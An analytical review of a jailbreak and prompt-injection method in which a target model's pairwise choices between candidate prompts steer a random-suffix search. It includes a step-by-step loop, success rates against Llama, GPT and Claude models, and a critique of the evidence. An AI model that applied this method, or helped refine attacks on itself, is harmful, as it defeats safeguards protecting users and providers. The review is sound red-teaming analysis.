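Two tokens have no midpoint. Token 4,000 in a vocabulary isn't a compromise between tokens 3,000 and 5,000, so a search can't narrow an interval as Jamieson and colleagues do. Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024) observe more generally, in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, that text has no predefined notion of a step and that the distance between two texts can be completely arbitrary. This also rules out Scheinberg and Xiong's method, which compares many nearby points to find the direction in which a function improves fastest.

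Nie and colleagues distinguish feedback by how much it helps in choosing the next change. If a customer says the coffee is too hot, the barista knows to make it cooler, but if the customer says only that the temperature is wrong, the barista knows what to change but not in which direction. The attacker learns even less from a comparison of two prompts, which shows whether the last random change was an improvement but not which token to change next or what to replace it with.

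A search over suffixes can also get stuck, because the objective isn't bowl-shaped. A suffix may be better than every suffix one change away and still be far from working.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. A model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer whenever it receives the same question, so nine votes provide no more information than one. Random sampling makes the answers vary, but it doesn't remove a systematic preference for, say, longer prompts.

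Theorists have also studied comparisons on discrete sets. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to use comparisons to find the best subset from a family of subsets of $n$ elements. About $n^2$ comparisons are enough, up to logarithmic factors, though for some families the computation between comparisons may take exponential time. But Cohen-Addad and colleagues assume that each element adds a fixed weight to the total, whereas a token's effect depends on the tokens around it.

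Even if each token contributed a fixed amount, independently of the others, finding the best suffix would take about 2.5 million comparisons. An attacker could settle one position at a time, but would have to search 100,000 possible tokens at each of 25 positions. An attack needs only a suffix that works, however, and can succeed in a few hundred queries, probably because many such suffixes exist and the search starts close to one.

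The theory closest to a suffix search comes from *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (Sudholt, 2018), which studies a very simple evolutionary algorithm on strings of $n$ bits. The algorithm keeps one string, flips a few bits at random and accepts the new string unless it looks worse. The paper models noise by flipping a random bit with probability $p$ just before each evaluation, so the algorithm sometimes scores a slightly different string from the one it holds.

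How much noise the algorithm tolerates depends heavily on the task. Earlier work had shown that when the goal is to maximize the number of ones in an $n$-bit string, the algorithm tolerates noise up to about $(\log n)/n$. Sudholt examined a task that counts only the unbroken run of ones at the start, so accepting one bad change there can wipe out nearly all the progress so far. The limit for this task is about $(\log n)/n^2$, and beyond it the running time grows faster than any polynomial. For 100-bit strings, ignoring constant factors, the two limits are 4.6% and 0.046%.

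A jailbreak suffix probably lies somewhere in between, since its tokens work partly together. Noise can sometimes be useful. Sudholt also analysed a landscape with many small dips on a general slope, where noise helps a hill climber escape dips that would otherwise trap it. Occasionally accepting a worse suffix by mistake might likewise help a search that has run out of good changes.

### Why a comparison works better than a rating

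An attacker who can ask the target to compare prompts can also ask it to rate them. But language models use rating scales very coarsely, so ratings are less useful than they first appear for tracking how much each change helped.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer harmless test questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. For each model, the three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of the ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. A scale from 0 to 20 gave somewhat more informative ratings, but the preference for round numbers persisted even on odd ranges.

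Small models do worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven of them 524 trivia questions, and on average they stated a confidence of at least 95% in 92% of their answers. Their average confidence was lower on harder questions, so they did have some relevant information, but little of it showed in the individual ratings. The wording of the request also matters. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings from three formats, and the correlations were all well below 0.6, with one slightly negative.

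Coarse ratings can still separate right answers from wrong ones. In Dai and Wang's tests, a right answer had roughly a 74% to 88% chance of ranking above a wrong one, depending on the model. Hill climbing is harder because the attacker must compare two prompts that differ by a few tokens, and can't tell which is better if both get a 5.

A comparison doesn't need a scale that stays fixed between queries, because the model sees both candidates together. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, tested whether this helps, again with harmless questions. Five models answered multiple-choice questions from 14 datasets. Each model then saw pairs of questions with its own answers and chose the answer it was more confident in. The researchers calculated a confidence score for every question from these choices, using Bradley–Terry and two rating systems from competitive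 games.

They measured a model's accuracy when it could skip the questions it was least confident about. On average, confidence scores from comparisons beat direct ratings by 3.5 percentage points. The gain ranged from 1.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already good at direct ratings, to 6.1 for Llama 3.1 405B. The advantage is modest, and each score combined up to 15 comparisons, while hill climbing acts on a single comparison.

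*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* reviews earlier work by Raina and Gales that found a larger gap. They had models order 658 reading questions by difficulty. GPT-3.5's order had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true order when it compared questions, and 0.18 when it rated them directly.

Comparisons are less reliable when the two options are nearly tied. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models chose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, then chose again with the order reversed. They seldom preferred the worse passage both times, but they often contradicted themselves when they failed to notice the difference in quality. In about 75% of the tied pairs, the models' confidence was above 0.95 in both orders, so an attacker couldn't use stated confidence to tell when an answer was close to a guess.

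### The test on Qwen2.5-VL-72B

Zhang and colleagues, who presented their attack at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compared ratings with pairwise choices on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model that accepts both images and text. Because its weights are public, they could check its answers against its logits.

The test tracked a hill-climbing attack as it turned an image of a dog into an adversarial example, an image with small alterations that cause a model to misclassify it. The attack repeatedly altered a random square of pixels and used the model's true logit for the correct class to decide whether to keep the change. The model's verbal answers served only as measurements and did not guide the attack.

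At each step of the attack, Zhang and colleagues asked the model how confident it was that the image contained a dog, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, even though 0 wasn't on the scale. The logit changed gradually, but the rating mostly stayed the same, so an attacker who relied on the rating would have missed most of the small improvements. Zhang and colleagues saw the same clustering in closed models.

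They also had the model compare each altered image with the current one. Its choices tracked the logits well on average. The model sometimes accepted a change that made the attack worse, but only when the two logits were close. It more often rejected a change that would have helped. This pattern suits a hill climber, since the wrong acceptances set the search back only slightly. Closed models were more likely to accept a change, which would tend to produce more wrong acceptances and fewer missed gains.

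The comparisons still carried less information than the log-probabilities. In a larger test on 57 images, the attack fooled Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 82.5% of them when it used log-probabilities and on 47.4% when it used comparisons.

All of this evidence comes from images, and it may not carry over to jailbreak prompts. A model can judge which of two pictures looks less like a dog from the pictures themselves, where an alteration may simply cover part of the animal. To judge which of two prompts is more likely to get past its own refusal, it has to predict its own behaviour, often from a few meaningless tokens at the end of a request. A model could be good at the first task and poor at the second. Comparing a model's choices between jailbreak prompts with its log-probabilities for complying would test this directly, and is possible on any open model. The successful jailbreaks that Zhang and colleagues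 report are only indirect evidence that the models' choices were accurate.

### The loop, step by step

For jailbreaks, the loop is the same as in Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, except that the target's choice replaces the log-probability. Let $s_t$ be the suffix added to the request $x$ after $t$ rounds.

1. **Change.** Pick a random stretch of $s_t$ and replace its tokens with random ones to get a new suffix $s'$.
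2. **Compare.** Show the target both prompts and record its choice $c_t$, which is 1 if it picks $x \oplus s'$ as closer to the attacker's goal and 0 if it picks $x \oplus s_t$.
3. **Accept or reject.** Set
$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s' & \text{if } c_t = 1, \\ s_t & \text{if } c_t = 0. \end{cases}$$
4. **Test.** Send the current prompt $x \oplus s_{t+1}$ to the target by itself, as an ordinary request. Stop if the judge finds a jailbreak, $J(x, M(x \oplus s_{t+1})) = 1$. Otherwise start again, until the query budget runs out.

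The attacker needs the separate test because a comparison doesn't show whether either prompt works. If the target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the attacker needs a new test only after accepting a change, so comparisons use most of the budget.

In this loop, the target compares two prompts, not two responses. It hasn't answered either prompt when it chooses, so its choice is a prediction of its own behaviour. By contrast, people who compare outputs to train a model read both before choosing, and TAP's evaluator scores replies that the target has already written.

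When Shrivastava and colleagues hid GPT-4o's answers and had it compare only the questions, their accuracy measure fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, below the 84.0% from direct ratings with the answers in view. The task was harmless and quite different from jailbreaking, but it shows that a model can lose much of the advantage of comparisons when it has to judge in advance, although its forecasts are still quite informative.

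Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model will answer comparisons that help an attack on itself because a comparison appears less harmful than the request, and so is less likely to set off a refusal. This is plausible because safety training mainly concerns what a model writes, and a choice between two options contains no harmful material. Assessing harmful prompts also has legitimate uses, such as safety classification.

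### Why wrong acceptances do more damage than missed gains

The loop can err by rejecting a change that would have helped or by accepting one that does harm. These two errors have different effects, as a small calculation shows.

Let $q$ be the share of random changes that help. The comparer accepts a share $a$ of these helpful changes and a share $b$ of the harmful ones. If every change moves the search one step forwards or backwards, the average progress per comparison is

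$$g = qa - (1-q)\,b.$$

Suppose that one change in five helps ($q = 0.2$) and that the comparer accepts 60% of the helpful ones ($a = 0.6$). A perfect comparer would gain 0.20 steps per query and need 50 queries to advance ten steps. The imperfect one does as follows:

| Harmful changes accepted | Correct decisions | Net steps per query | Average queries for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 0.12 | 83 |
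| 5% | 88% | 0.08 | 125 |
| 10% | 84% | 0.04 | 250 |
| 15% | 80% | 0 | No average progress |
| 20% | 76% | −0.04 | Moves backwards |

In the top row, the comparer misses 40% of the helpful changes. The search is slower than with a perfect comparer, but the suffix never gets worse. Rejecting an improvement leaves the current suffix unchanged and wastes only one query, and similar improvements may come up again.

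A wrong acceptance replaces the current suffix with a worse one. Harmful changes are four times as common as helpful ones here, so the comparer must be four times as likely to accept a helpful change as a harmful one for the gains to offset the losses. It reaches that point at 15%.

Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a comparer can guide an attack. A comparer at break-even is right 80% of the time. One that rejected every change would also be right 80% of the time, but the search would never move. One that was right 75% of the time on both helpful and harmful changes would set the search back 0.05 steps per query.

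The break-even point also shifts during a search. As the suffix improves, there are usually fewer ways to improve it, so $q$ falls. A comparer that accepts 60% of helpful changes and 10% of harmful ones stops making progress once fewer than one change in seven helps. The search then stays near that level of quality, even though better suffixes exist.

The example's least realistic assumption is that all steps are equal. If wrong acceptances happen mostly when the gap is small, as in the image test, each one sets the search back by less than a full step. If the comparer accepts 10% of harmful changes but each sets the search back by only a fifth of a step, net progress is 0.104 steps per query instead of 0.04. Whether the loop works therefore depends on the size of the errors as well as their number.

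An attack can also succeed by luck. With no average progress, the search drifts at random, but in the example about 15% of runs would still get ten steps ahead of their starting point at some time within 200 queries. Since the attacker tests the accepted prompts along the way, reaching a working suffix once is enough. A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the comparisons guided the search. A good control would run the same loop but accept prompts at random, at the same rate and with the same number of tests.

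### How the comparisons break down

Some models can't make the comparison at all. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a much smaller relative of the model in their signal test, always picked the first of two images, even when the order was swapped. If the current candidate comes first, such a model rejects every change and the search stays where it started. If the new candidate comes first, the model accepts every change, and in the example above the search would lose 0.6 steps per query. When Zhang and colleagues started from images that a transfer attack had already altered, the search didn't improve on the transfer attack's success rate on this model.

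The question can also be too complicated for a model that handles simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models mistake the object in an image for a particular other object, so the models had to judge both whether the wrong object seemed present and whether the real one seemed absent. The Qwen and Llama models couldn't tell which image came closer to meeting both conditions, and the attack failed on all of them, though it worked on some stronger models.

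Milder preferences for one position are harder to spot. They amount to adding a constant $\beta$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{accept } s') = \sigma(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}} + \beta),$$

where $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ are the two prompts' scores. A positive $\beta$ favours the new prompt and a negative one favours the current prompt.

A bias towards the current prompt can help the attacker. If each change raises or lowers the score by 1, and one in five helps, an unbiased comparer accepts 73% of the helpful changes and 27% of the harmful ones, so the search loses 0.07 steps per query. With a bias of $\beta = -2$ towards the current prompt, the comparer accepts only 27% of the helpful changes and 5% of the harmful ones, and the search gains 0.016 steps per query.

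The biased comparer works much like threshold selection, a known remedy for noise in evolutionary search. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) explains that most real improvements are small, so many apparent ones are just noise, and a worse candidate that looks better can replace a better one. Threshold selection addresses this problem by accepting a new candidate only if its score exceeds the old one's by a set margin. A single choice between two prompts doesn't show how much better one is, so the attacker can't apply such a threshold directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest majority votes over several queries as a possible improvement, but these would use more of the query budget and help only to the extent that the errors are independent.

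Wrong choices can also be inconsistent with one another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Shrivastava and colleagues found that real models sometimes have circular preferences, where C beats A. A hill climber could then accept C over A, B over C and A over B, returning to its original suffix even though each change won its comparison. Because the search keeps no scores, it would not detect the cycle.

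The target can also refuse to compare, as GPT-4o mini consistently did when the candidates were jailbreak prompts. The same model made comparisons in the tests with images and with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model is processing, so its refusal evidently depended on what it was asked to compare. Refusal is the most useful of the failures for a defender because it doesn't require the model to be less capable.

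## What happened when models were asked to compare attacks on themselves

Zhang and colleagues tried the loop on six models that would answer the comparison question. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, allowed 200 queries for each, and used two smaller language models as judges. The search began from templates and suffixes that Andriushchenko and colleagues had tailored to particular models, which gave it a strong start. Zhang's team also measured how often the starting prompt worked by itself, and ran the earlier random search on the four models whose log-probabilities were available.

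These are the success rates per request. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, which show how far a rate measured on 50 requests could be from the true one:

| Target model | Starting prompt | Search with log-probabilities | Search with comparisons | Mean queries, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% (93–100%) | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% (93–100%) | 15.2 |
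| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% (93–100%) | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% (90–100%) | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% (93–100%) | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% (28–54%) | 79.3 |

The choice of 50 requests can't explain the rise in any row. With 0 successes in 50 requests, the true success rate could be as high as 7%, still far below the bottom of Claude Sonnet 4's range.

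The Claude results matter most because an attacker can't get log-probabilities from Claude. Sonnet 3.5 resisted every request at the start and none by the end. Sonnet 4, a newer model, still resisted 30 of the 50 at the end.

The query averages evidently leave out failed runs. Thirty failures of 200 queries each would alone bring Sonnet 4's average over all 50 requests to 120, well above the reported 79.3. If the failed runs each took all 200 queries, the attack used about 7,600 queries to get 20 jailbreaks from Sonnet 4, or about 380 per jailbreak.

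The table omits GPT-4o mini because it refused to compare jailbreak prompts. All six rows are for models that cooperated with the search, so the near-perfect rates in five of them are weak evidence of how often a new model would cooperate.

Zhang and colleagues varied the attack's starting point on two models, and it mattered on one of them. On Sonnet 3.5, starting from a random suffix lowered the success rate from 100% to 78% (65–87%) and raised the average number of queries from 12.5 to 27.9. On Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate stayed at 100% and the average number of queries rose only from 15.2 to 16.6. They describe the two starting points as a "strong template" and a "random suffix", so it is unclear whether the random start also dropped the hand-written text around the request.

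The judges may have inflated all these rates. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), people checked the verdicts of automated judges and found that the judges overstated attack success by up to 213%, reporting about three times the true rate in the worst case. A search also gives a judge more chances to be wrong than a single test of the starting prompt does. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, it will flag at least one of 6 replies 17% of the time and at least one of 50 replies 78% of the time.

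There is weak evidence of this on GPT-4 Turbo. The starting prompt worked on 54% of requests, while Andriushchenko and colleagues got 28% from their template alone, counting only the most harmful score as a success. But the starting prompt also included a ready-made suffix, which could explain the difference.

### How much of the success came from the comparisons

Zhang and colleagues report two baselines for their attacks, one without search and one that uses log-probabilities. They report no control run in which a coin flip decides whether to keep each change, so some or all of the improvement could have come from trying many prompts.

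This is a serious problem for the GPT results. On GPT-4.1 mini, the starting prompt already worked on 14 requests. If each of those took one query, the other 35 successes took about 6.5 queries each, including both comparisons and tests. A search can't improve a suffix much in so few rounds. As a rough check, suppose every random suffix had a 28% chance of working on any request. An attacker who tried suffixes blindly would need 3.6 attempts on average and would succeed within ten attempts 96% of the time. Blind trying would probably do worse in practice, since the requests on which the first prompt failed are likely to be harder, but the comparisons still may not have contributed much.

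On the same model, the log-probability search reached only 56%, against 98% with comparisons. This is surprising because an exact signal should guide a hill climb at least as well as a noisy substitute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that optimizing directly for a compliant opening may trigger the model's defences, while harmless-looking comparisons don't. That doesn't explain the gap very well, because the final prompt contains the same harmful request in both attacks.

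A more mundane possibility is that the compliant first word was often missing from the short list of tokens whose log-probabilities the interface shows, which would leave the log-probability search with no signal. That search may also have run out of queries. Its original form could use up to 10,000 iterations, and He and colleagues found that changing the budget can reverse which of two attacks looks stronger. Whatever the reason, the two searches must have differed in something besides the accuracy of their signal.

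Attackers could also jailbreak Claude Sonnet 3.5 without asking it to compare attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a template with a suffix they had found on GPT-4 and tried it on Sonnet 3.5 with random restarts, without doing any search on Sonnet itself. They jailbroke 96% of the 50 requests, two fewer than the comparison search did. The starting prompt in the comparison experiment failed every time, so it must have been weaker or had too few tries.

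Claude Sonnet 4's starting prompt never worked and its successful searches were long, which looks like better evidence for guidance, but a blind search would produce about the same numbers. If each query had the same chance of success, about 1 in 390, then 40% of requests would succeed within 200 queries, and those successes would take 92 queries on average. The measured average was 79.3, and with only 20 successes it could easily be off by 13 or more. If the comparisons had been steadily improving the suffix, later prompts should have worked more often than earlier ones, which would raise the average. Differences in difficulty between requests lower it, however, so this result doesn't rule out guidance. The full list of query counts would be more informative than the average.

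The Llama-3.1-70B result is harder to explain by luck. If each query had the same chance of success, an average of 15.2 queries would imply a 6.6% chance per query, and the starting prompt would fail on all 50 requests only about 3% of the time. Later prompts were therefore probably better than the first. The comparisons may have improved them, or the first prompt may have been so bad for this model that almost any change helped.

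Studies of other attacks suggest that blind trying can be effective. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran five optimization attacks on four open models and saved the prompt from every step. They then drew 50 replies to each saved prompt to see whether later prompts worked better than the first. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved its prompts. The other attacks succeeded because of good starting prompts and the number of replies drawn. Even with no attack, sending Llama 3.1 8B each plain request 50 times produced at least one harmful answer for 46% of requests, and sending it 1,000 times raised that to 65%. All four models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

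*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that sends random variations of a request until one works. When the researchers sent the successful text prompts again under ordinary random sampling, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time. The attack had succeeded mostly by luck. A prompt that an attacker has improved should work more reliably. Nobody seems to have published the same check for prompts found by comparison.

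Random changes have limited effect, though. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, gave 17 models 25 random variations of each request, with no feedback and the models set to pick their most likely token. On the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, the best kinds of variation raised the success rate by roughly 11 to 21 percentage points. Adding random strings to the request, the closest match to a random suffix, was much less effective than changing individual characters. Without a strong template, random variation therefore wouldn't raise the success rate on a model from 0% to 100% in 15 queries, and how far it would get with one is unknown.

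The nearest thing to the missing control comes from later work by two members of the same team. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, trained a small model to write prompt injections, and had a separate model compare each new suffix with the best one so far. They then removed the parts of the attack one at a time, on a set of simulated banking tasks:

| Version of the attack | GPT-5-nano | GPT-4.1-nano |
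|---|---|---|
| Training and comparisons | 36.6% | 97.7% |
| Training only | 25.0% | 95.1% |
| Comparisons only | 19.4% | 88.3% |
| Neither | 17.4% | 90.5% |

With training, comparisons added nearly 12 points on the harder target. Without it, they added 2 points on GPT-5-nano, or about three attacks out of 144, and nothing on GPT-4.1-nano. The untrained version is closer to hill climbing because it uses comparisons only to choose which suffix to build on. These results don't establish how much comparisons help in jailbreaks, since an outside model made the comparisons and the attack was a different one. They do show that an attack that uses comparisons can do well even when the comparisons contribute very little.

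The jailbreak experiment is good evidence that the procedure works as a whole, with its strong templates, random changes and repeated tests, but weak evidence that the target's answers steered the search. Replacing those answers with coin flips would be an easy way to test whether they did, as it would need at most 10,000 queries per model.

### Images and prompt injections

The image experiment happens to include something close to a control. Zhang and colleagues took 57 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and tried to make models miss the object in each one. The attack could change each colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255 and use up to 1,000 queries. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B always picks the first image, so its choices gave the search no information, and the attack fooled it on 3 of the 57 images. The attack fooled the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose choices tracked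 its logits, on 27.

The same attack with log-probabilities fooled the small model on 93.0% of the images, so the model wasn't simply harder to fool. The attack nearly always failed when the model's comparisons were useless and worked about half the time when they were informative. The control is imperfect because a model that always gives the same answer makes the search keep every change or none, while random answers would make it keep some and reject others. Even so, this contrast is the paper's clearest sign that comparisons can guide a search.

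The attack did better when it began from pictures already altered to fool CLIP, a family of open models that match images to text. On Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, comparisons alone fooled the model on 26.3% of images, the altered pictures alone on 57.9%, and the combination on 71.9%. The comparisons therefore added 14 percentage points, or eight images, to the success rate the attacker could reach without querying the target during the search.

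The gains were smaller when the goal was to make the model identify an image as a particular wrong object. The largest was on GPT-5 mini, from 70.1% to 79.0%. That is about five of the 57 images, a difference small enough to be chance.

For prompt injection, the models had ordinary jobs such as summarizing a document or reviewing code, and the injected instruction told them to do something else, such as reveal private data. The percentages correspond to 56 or 57 test cases per model, so each has a margin of error of up to 13 points:

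| Target model | Before search | Search with log-probabilities | Search with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | Not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Not available | 62.5% |

Searches guided by comparisons did as well as those guided by log-probabilities. On the two GPT models, the results differ by a single case. A model's judgments of text about itself may be almost as informative as its log-probabilities. Or any long series of random changes may have done as well as both searches, in which case neither signal mattered much.

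*Learning to Inject* gives some support to the first reading. On two small open models, adding random strings to an injection did no better than the bare instruction (9.7% against 11.2% on Qwen3-4B, and 5.9% against 6.7% on Gemma3-4B). A search that altered the best suffix so far, guided partly by an outside model's preferences, reached 30.0% and 26.3%. If each case got only one random string, the difference could again come from the number of tries. The guided search also had information about whether each injection had worked, which an attacker could use without any comparisons.

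Together, the experiments make it likely that the signal is real and not limited to images. Its strength for jailbreak prompts is the least certain finding.

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger and better models judge comparisons more accurately and are therefore more vulnerable. They call this a security paradox, since it means that improving a model also helps the people attacking it. Their best evidence is the image experiment on three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL:

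| Model | Fooled with comparisons | Fooled with log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 5.3% | 93.0% |
| 7B | 21.0% | 96.5% |
| 72B | 47.4% | 82.5% |

The first column of results rises steeply with model size, and the difference between the smallest and largest models is too big to be chance. The second column, where the attacker has log-probabilities, doesn't rise, and the largest model was if anything the hardest of the three to fool. The models' ability to tell the attacker which image was better did grow with size.

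The two Llama-3.2 vision models show this even more clearly. With comparisons, the 90B model was barely more vulnerable than the 11B model. With log-probabilities, the attack fooled the 11B model on 45.6% of images and the 90B model on only 10.5%. Oddly, the 90B model did worse against comparisons than against exact values, which suggests that the log-probability attack wasn't working properly on it. Similarly, attacks that aimed at a particular wrong object failed on the Qwen and Llama models with comparisons but sometimes succeeded with log-probabilities. They had failed because these models couldn't give useful comparisons, not because the models were robust.

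The pattern is much less clear in the closed models. Claude Sonnet 4 is more capable than Sonnet 3.5 but was far harder to jailbreak, with an attack success rate of 40%, compared with 100% for Sonnet 3.5. In the prompt-injection test, GPT-4o was somewhat harder to attack than GPT-4o mini, even though GPT-4o mini had an extra protective system prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was slightly easier to attack than the smaller Haiku 3.5, as the paradox predicts, but Haiku also had extra protection, and the gap is within the margin of error. The jailbreak results for Llama 3.1 fit the paradox better, since the 70B model was jailbroken with half as many queries as the 8B model.

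The claim conflates a model's ability to compare two attacks, its willingness to compare them, and its ability to resist the prompt that the search finally produces. Capability mainly affects the first. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was willing to compare attacks but couldn't do it. The other experiments showed that GPT-4o mini could make comparisons, but it was unwilling to when the candidates were jailbreak prompts.

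A model that resists helping to refine an attack may also be vulnerable to a prompt refined by another model. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (2024) studied an attack in which the target helps to refine the prompt used against it. Claude 3 models resisted that step, but when GPT-4 Turbo refined the prompt instead, the attack succeeded against Claude 3 Opus 80% of the time.

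The attack may have succeeded less often on Sonnet 4 because the model refused some comparisons, answered them badly, or answered them well and resisted the resulting prompts. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened, and the right lesson for a developer depends on the cause.

Larger models may even be more resistant. Vega and colleagues found that they tended to be safer against random variations, where the attacker gets no help from the target. The paradox therefore seems to hold mostly at the lower end of capability, where models first become able to compare attacks. Once a model can compare them well enough to guide a search, further gains in capability probably matter less than what its safety training covers.

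### Replications and newer models

No independent replication of the attack seems to have appeared by December 2026. The security company Promptfoo lists it in a catalogue of known vulnerabilities and notes that the findings haven't been independently verified. *Learning to Inject* builds on the method but doesn't repeat the experiment.

There also seem to be no published tests of the method on models released in 2026. The newest model in the jailbreak experiment was Claude Sonnet 4, and the newest in any of the experiments was GPT-5 mini, both from 2025. This is a large gap, because comparisons would be most useful to an attacker on models that don't provide log-probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra.

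Results from other attacks are a poor guide to how newer models would do against the comparison attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three recent Claude models with tree search and with persuasive rewriting, and counted a success only when at least four of five judges agreed. Persuasion, which uses no feedback and makes a single attempt, succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. It did almost as well as the full tree search on Fable 5.1 but far worse than it on the other two. Vulnerability did not track version number or age, so results from even a careful test of the comparison attack on one of these models might not hold for the next.

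## Preferences from an outside judge and attackers trained on them

In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the target compares prompts it hasn't answered yet, so the search can stall if the target refuses or compares them badly. An attacker can avoid this dependence by having another model read the target's replies and choose the better one. Attackers can also use preferences to train a model that writes attack prompts. The model learns from pairs in which one prompt worked better than the other, and can then write prompts for new requests without a new search.

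### Comparing replies instead of prompts

Suppose an attacker has a prompt $p$ that got the reply $y$, and makes a small change to turn it into $p'$. The attacker sends $p'$ to the target, gets a reply $y'$, and asks a judge whether $y$ or $y'$ is closer to the goal. Each round takes one call to the target, and a successful reply ends the search without a separate test. The attacker chooses the judge model, so the target's provider doesn't see the calls to it and can't train it to refuse them.

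Blank refusals are again the weak point, because a judge of replies can only guess when both prompts get the same one. A target that compares the prompts themselves could in principle still rank them. A judge of replies should therefore be most useful against targets whose refusals vary or that sometimes answer in part.

Most of the evidence on such judges comes from ordinary prompt optimization, the search for prompts that make a model better at harmless tasks. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) start with a small pool of prompts. Each round, they run two prompts picked at random and show a judge (GPT-5) the outputs but not the prompts. The judge picks the better output and explains what is wrong with the other. GPT-5 then uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

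Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO with GPT-4o on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions. GPT-4o averaged 71.3% with a plain prompt. PrefPO raised this to 87.5% when the judge could see the right answers and 83.9% when it couldn't. An attacker has no answer key, so the second figure is more relevant, and it is only one point above the 82.9% that GPT-4o got from ready-made prompts with worked examples. On a task about ambiguous sentences, PrefPO scored 81.8% with the answers and 67.7% without them, and more training questions didn't help the version without answers. Singhal and colleagues think the judge couldn't tell which outputs were better.

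Other parts of the method may matter more than the choice between outputs. On a set of 148 hard instructions, Singhal and colleagues started with GPT-4o as both judge and rewriter. Upgrading the rewriter to GPT-5 raised the success rate by 11.5 points, while upgrading the judge raised it by 6.1. The judge also writes a criticism, which a hill climber guided only by choices doesn't get.

A search can also score well with the judge without doing what the judge was supposed to check. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking. For example, an optimizer might tell the model to stay under 200 words when the instruction allowed 300, which makes the check easier to pass but worsens the answer. A separate judge flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts for such tricks, and 86% of those from TextGrad, an older method that repeatedly revises prompts using written criticism. It also flagged 13% of the original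 prompts, so the absolute figures are too high. In a jailbreak search, the equivalent is a reply that looks compliant but contains nothing harmful, like the advice on garden pests that Lapid and colleagues counted as a success.

### Duelling bandits

PrefPO picks its pairs at random, which wastes comparisons on prompts that are clearly bad. The theory of how to choose better pairs is called duelling bandits. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and has to find the best one while paying for every pull. In a duelling bandit problem, the gambler pulls two machines at a time and learns only which did better.

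Suppose a cooking website has four prompts for summarizing recipes, A, B, C and D, and $\mu(i,j)$ is the probability that a judge prefers prompt $i$'s summary of a random recipe to prompt $j$'s. A beats B 60% of the time and C 55% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and all three nearly always beat D. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other prompt more than half the time, so the website should use it.

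If C instead beats A 55% of the time and everything else stays the same, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner. The usual fallback is the Copeland score, the number of rivals that a prompt beats more than half the time. A, B and C each score 2 and D scores 0. The website can safely drop D, but the comparisons give no reason to prefer any one of the other three.

With four prompts there are only six pairs to compare. With 50 there are 1,225, and each needs several duels because the judge is noisy. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, use an algorithm called Double Thompson Sampling to spend the duels where they are most informative. It keeps a count $W_{ij}$ of how often prompt $i$ has beaten prompt $j$, and represents what it knows about the true win rate by a probability distribution,

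$$\theta_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}(W_{ij}+1,\ W_{ji}+1).$$

Each round goes as follows:

1. Keep only the prompts that could still plausibly have the highest Copeland score. Draw a random win rate from the distribution for each of their pairings, and pick the prompt that beats the most rivals in this draw.
2. Among the rivals that might still be as good as that prompt, draw again and pick the one that looks strongest against it.
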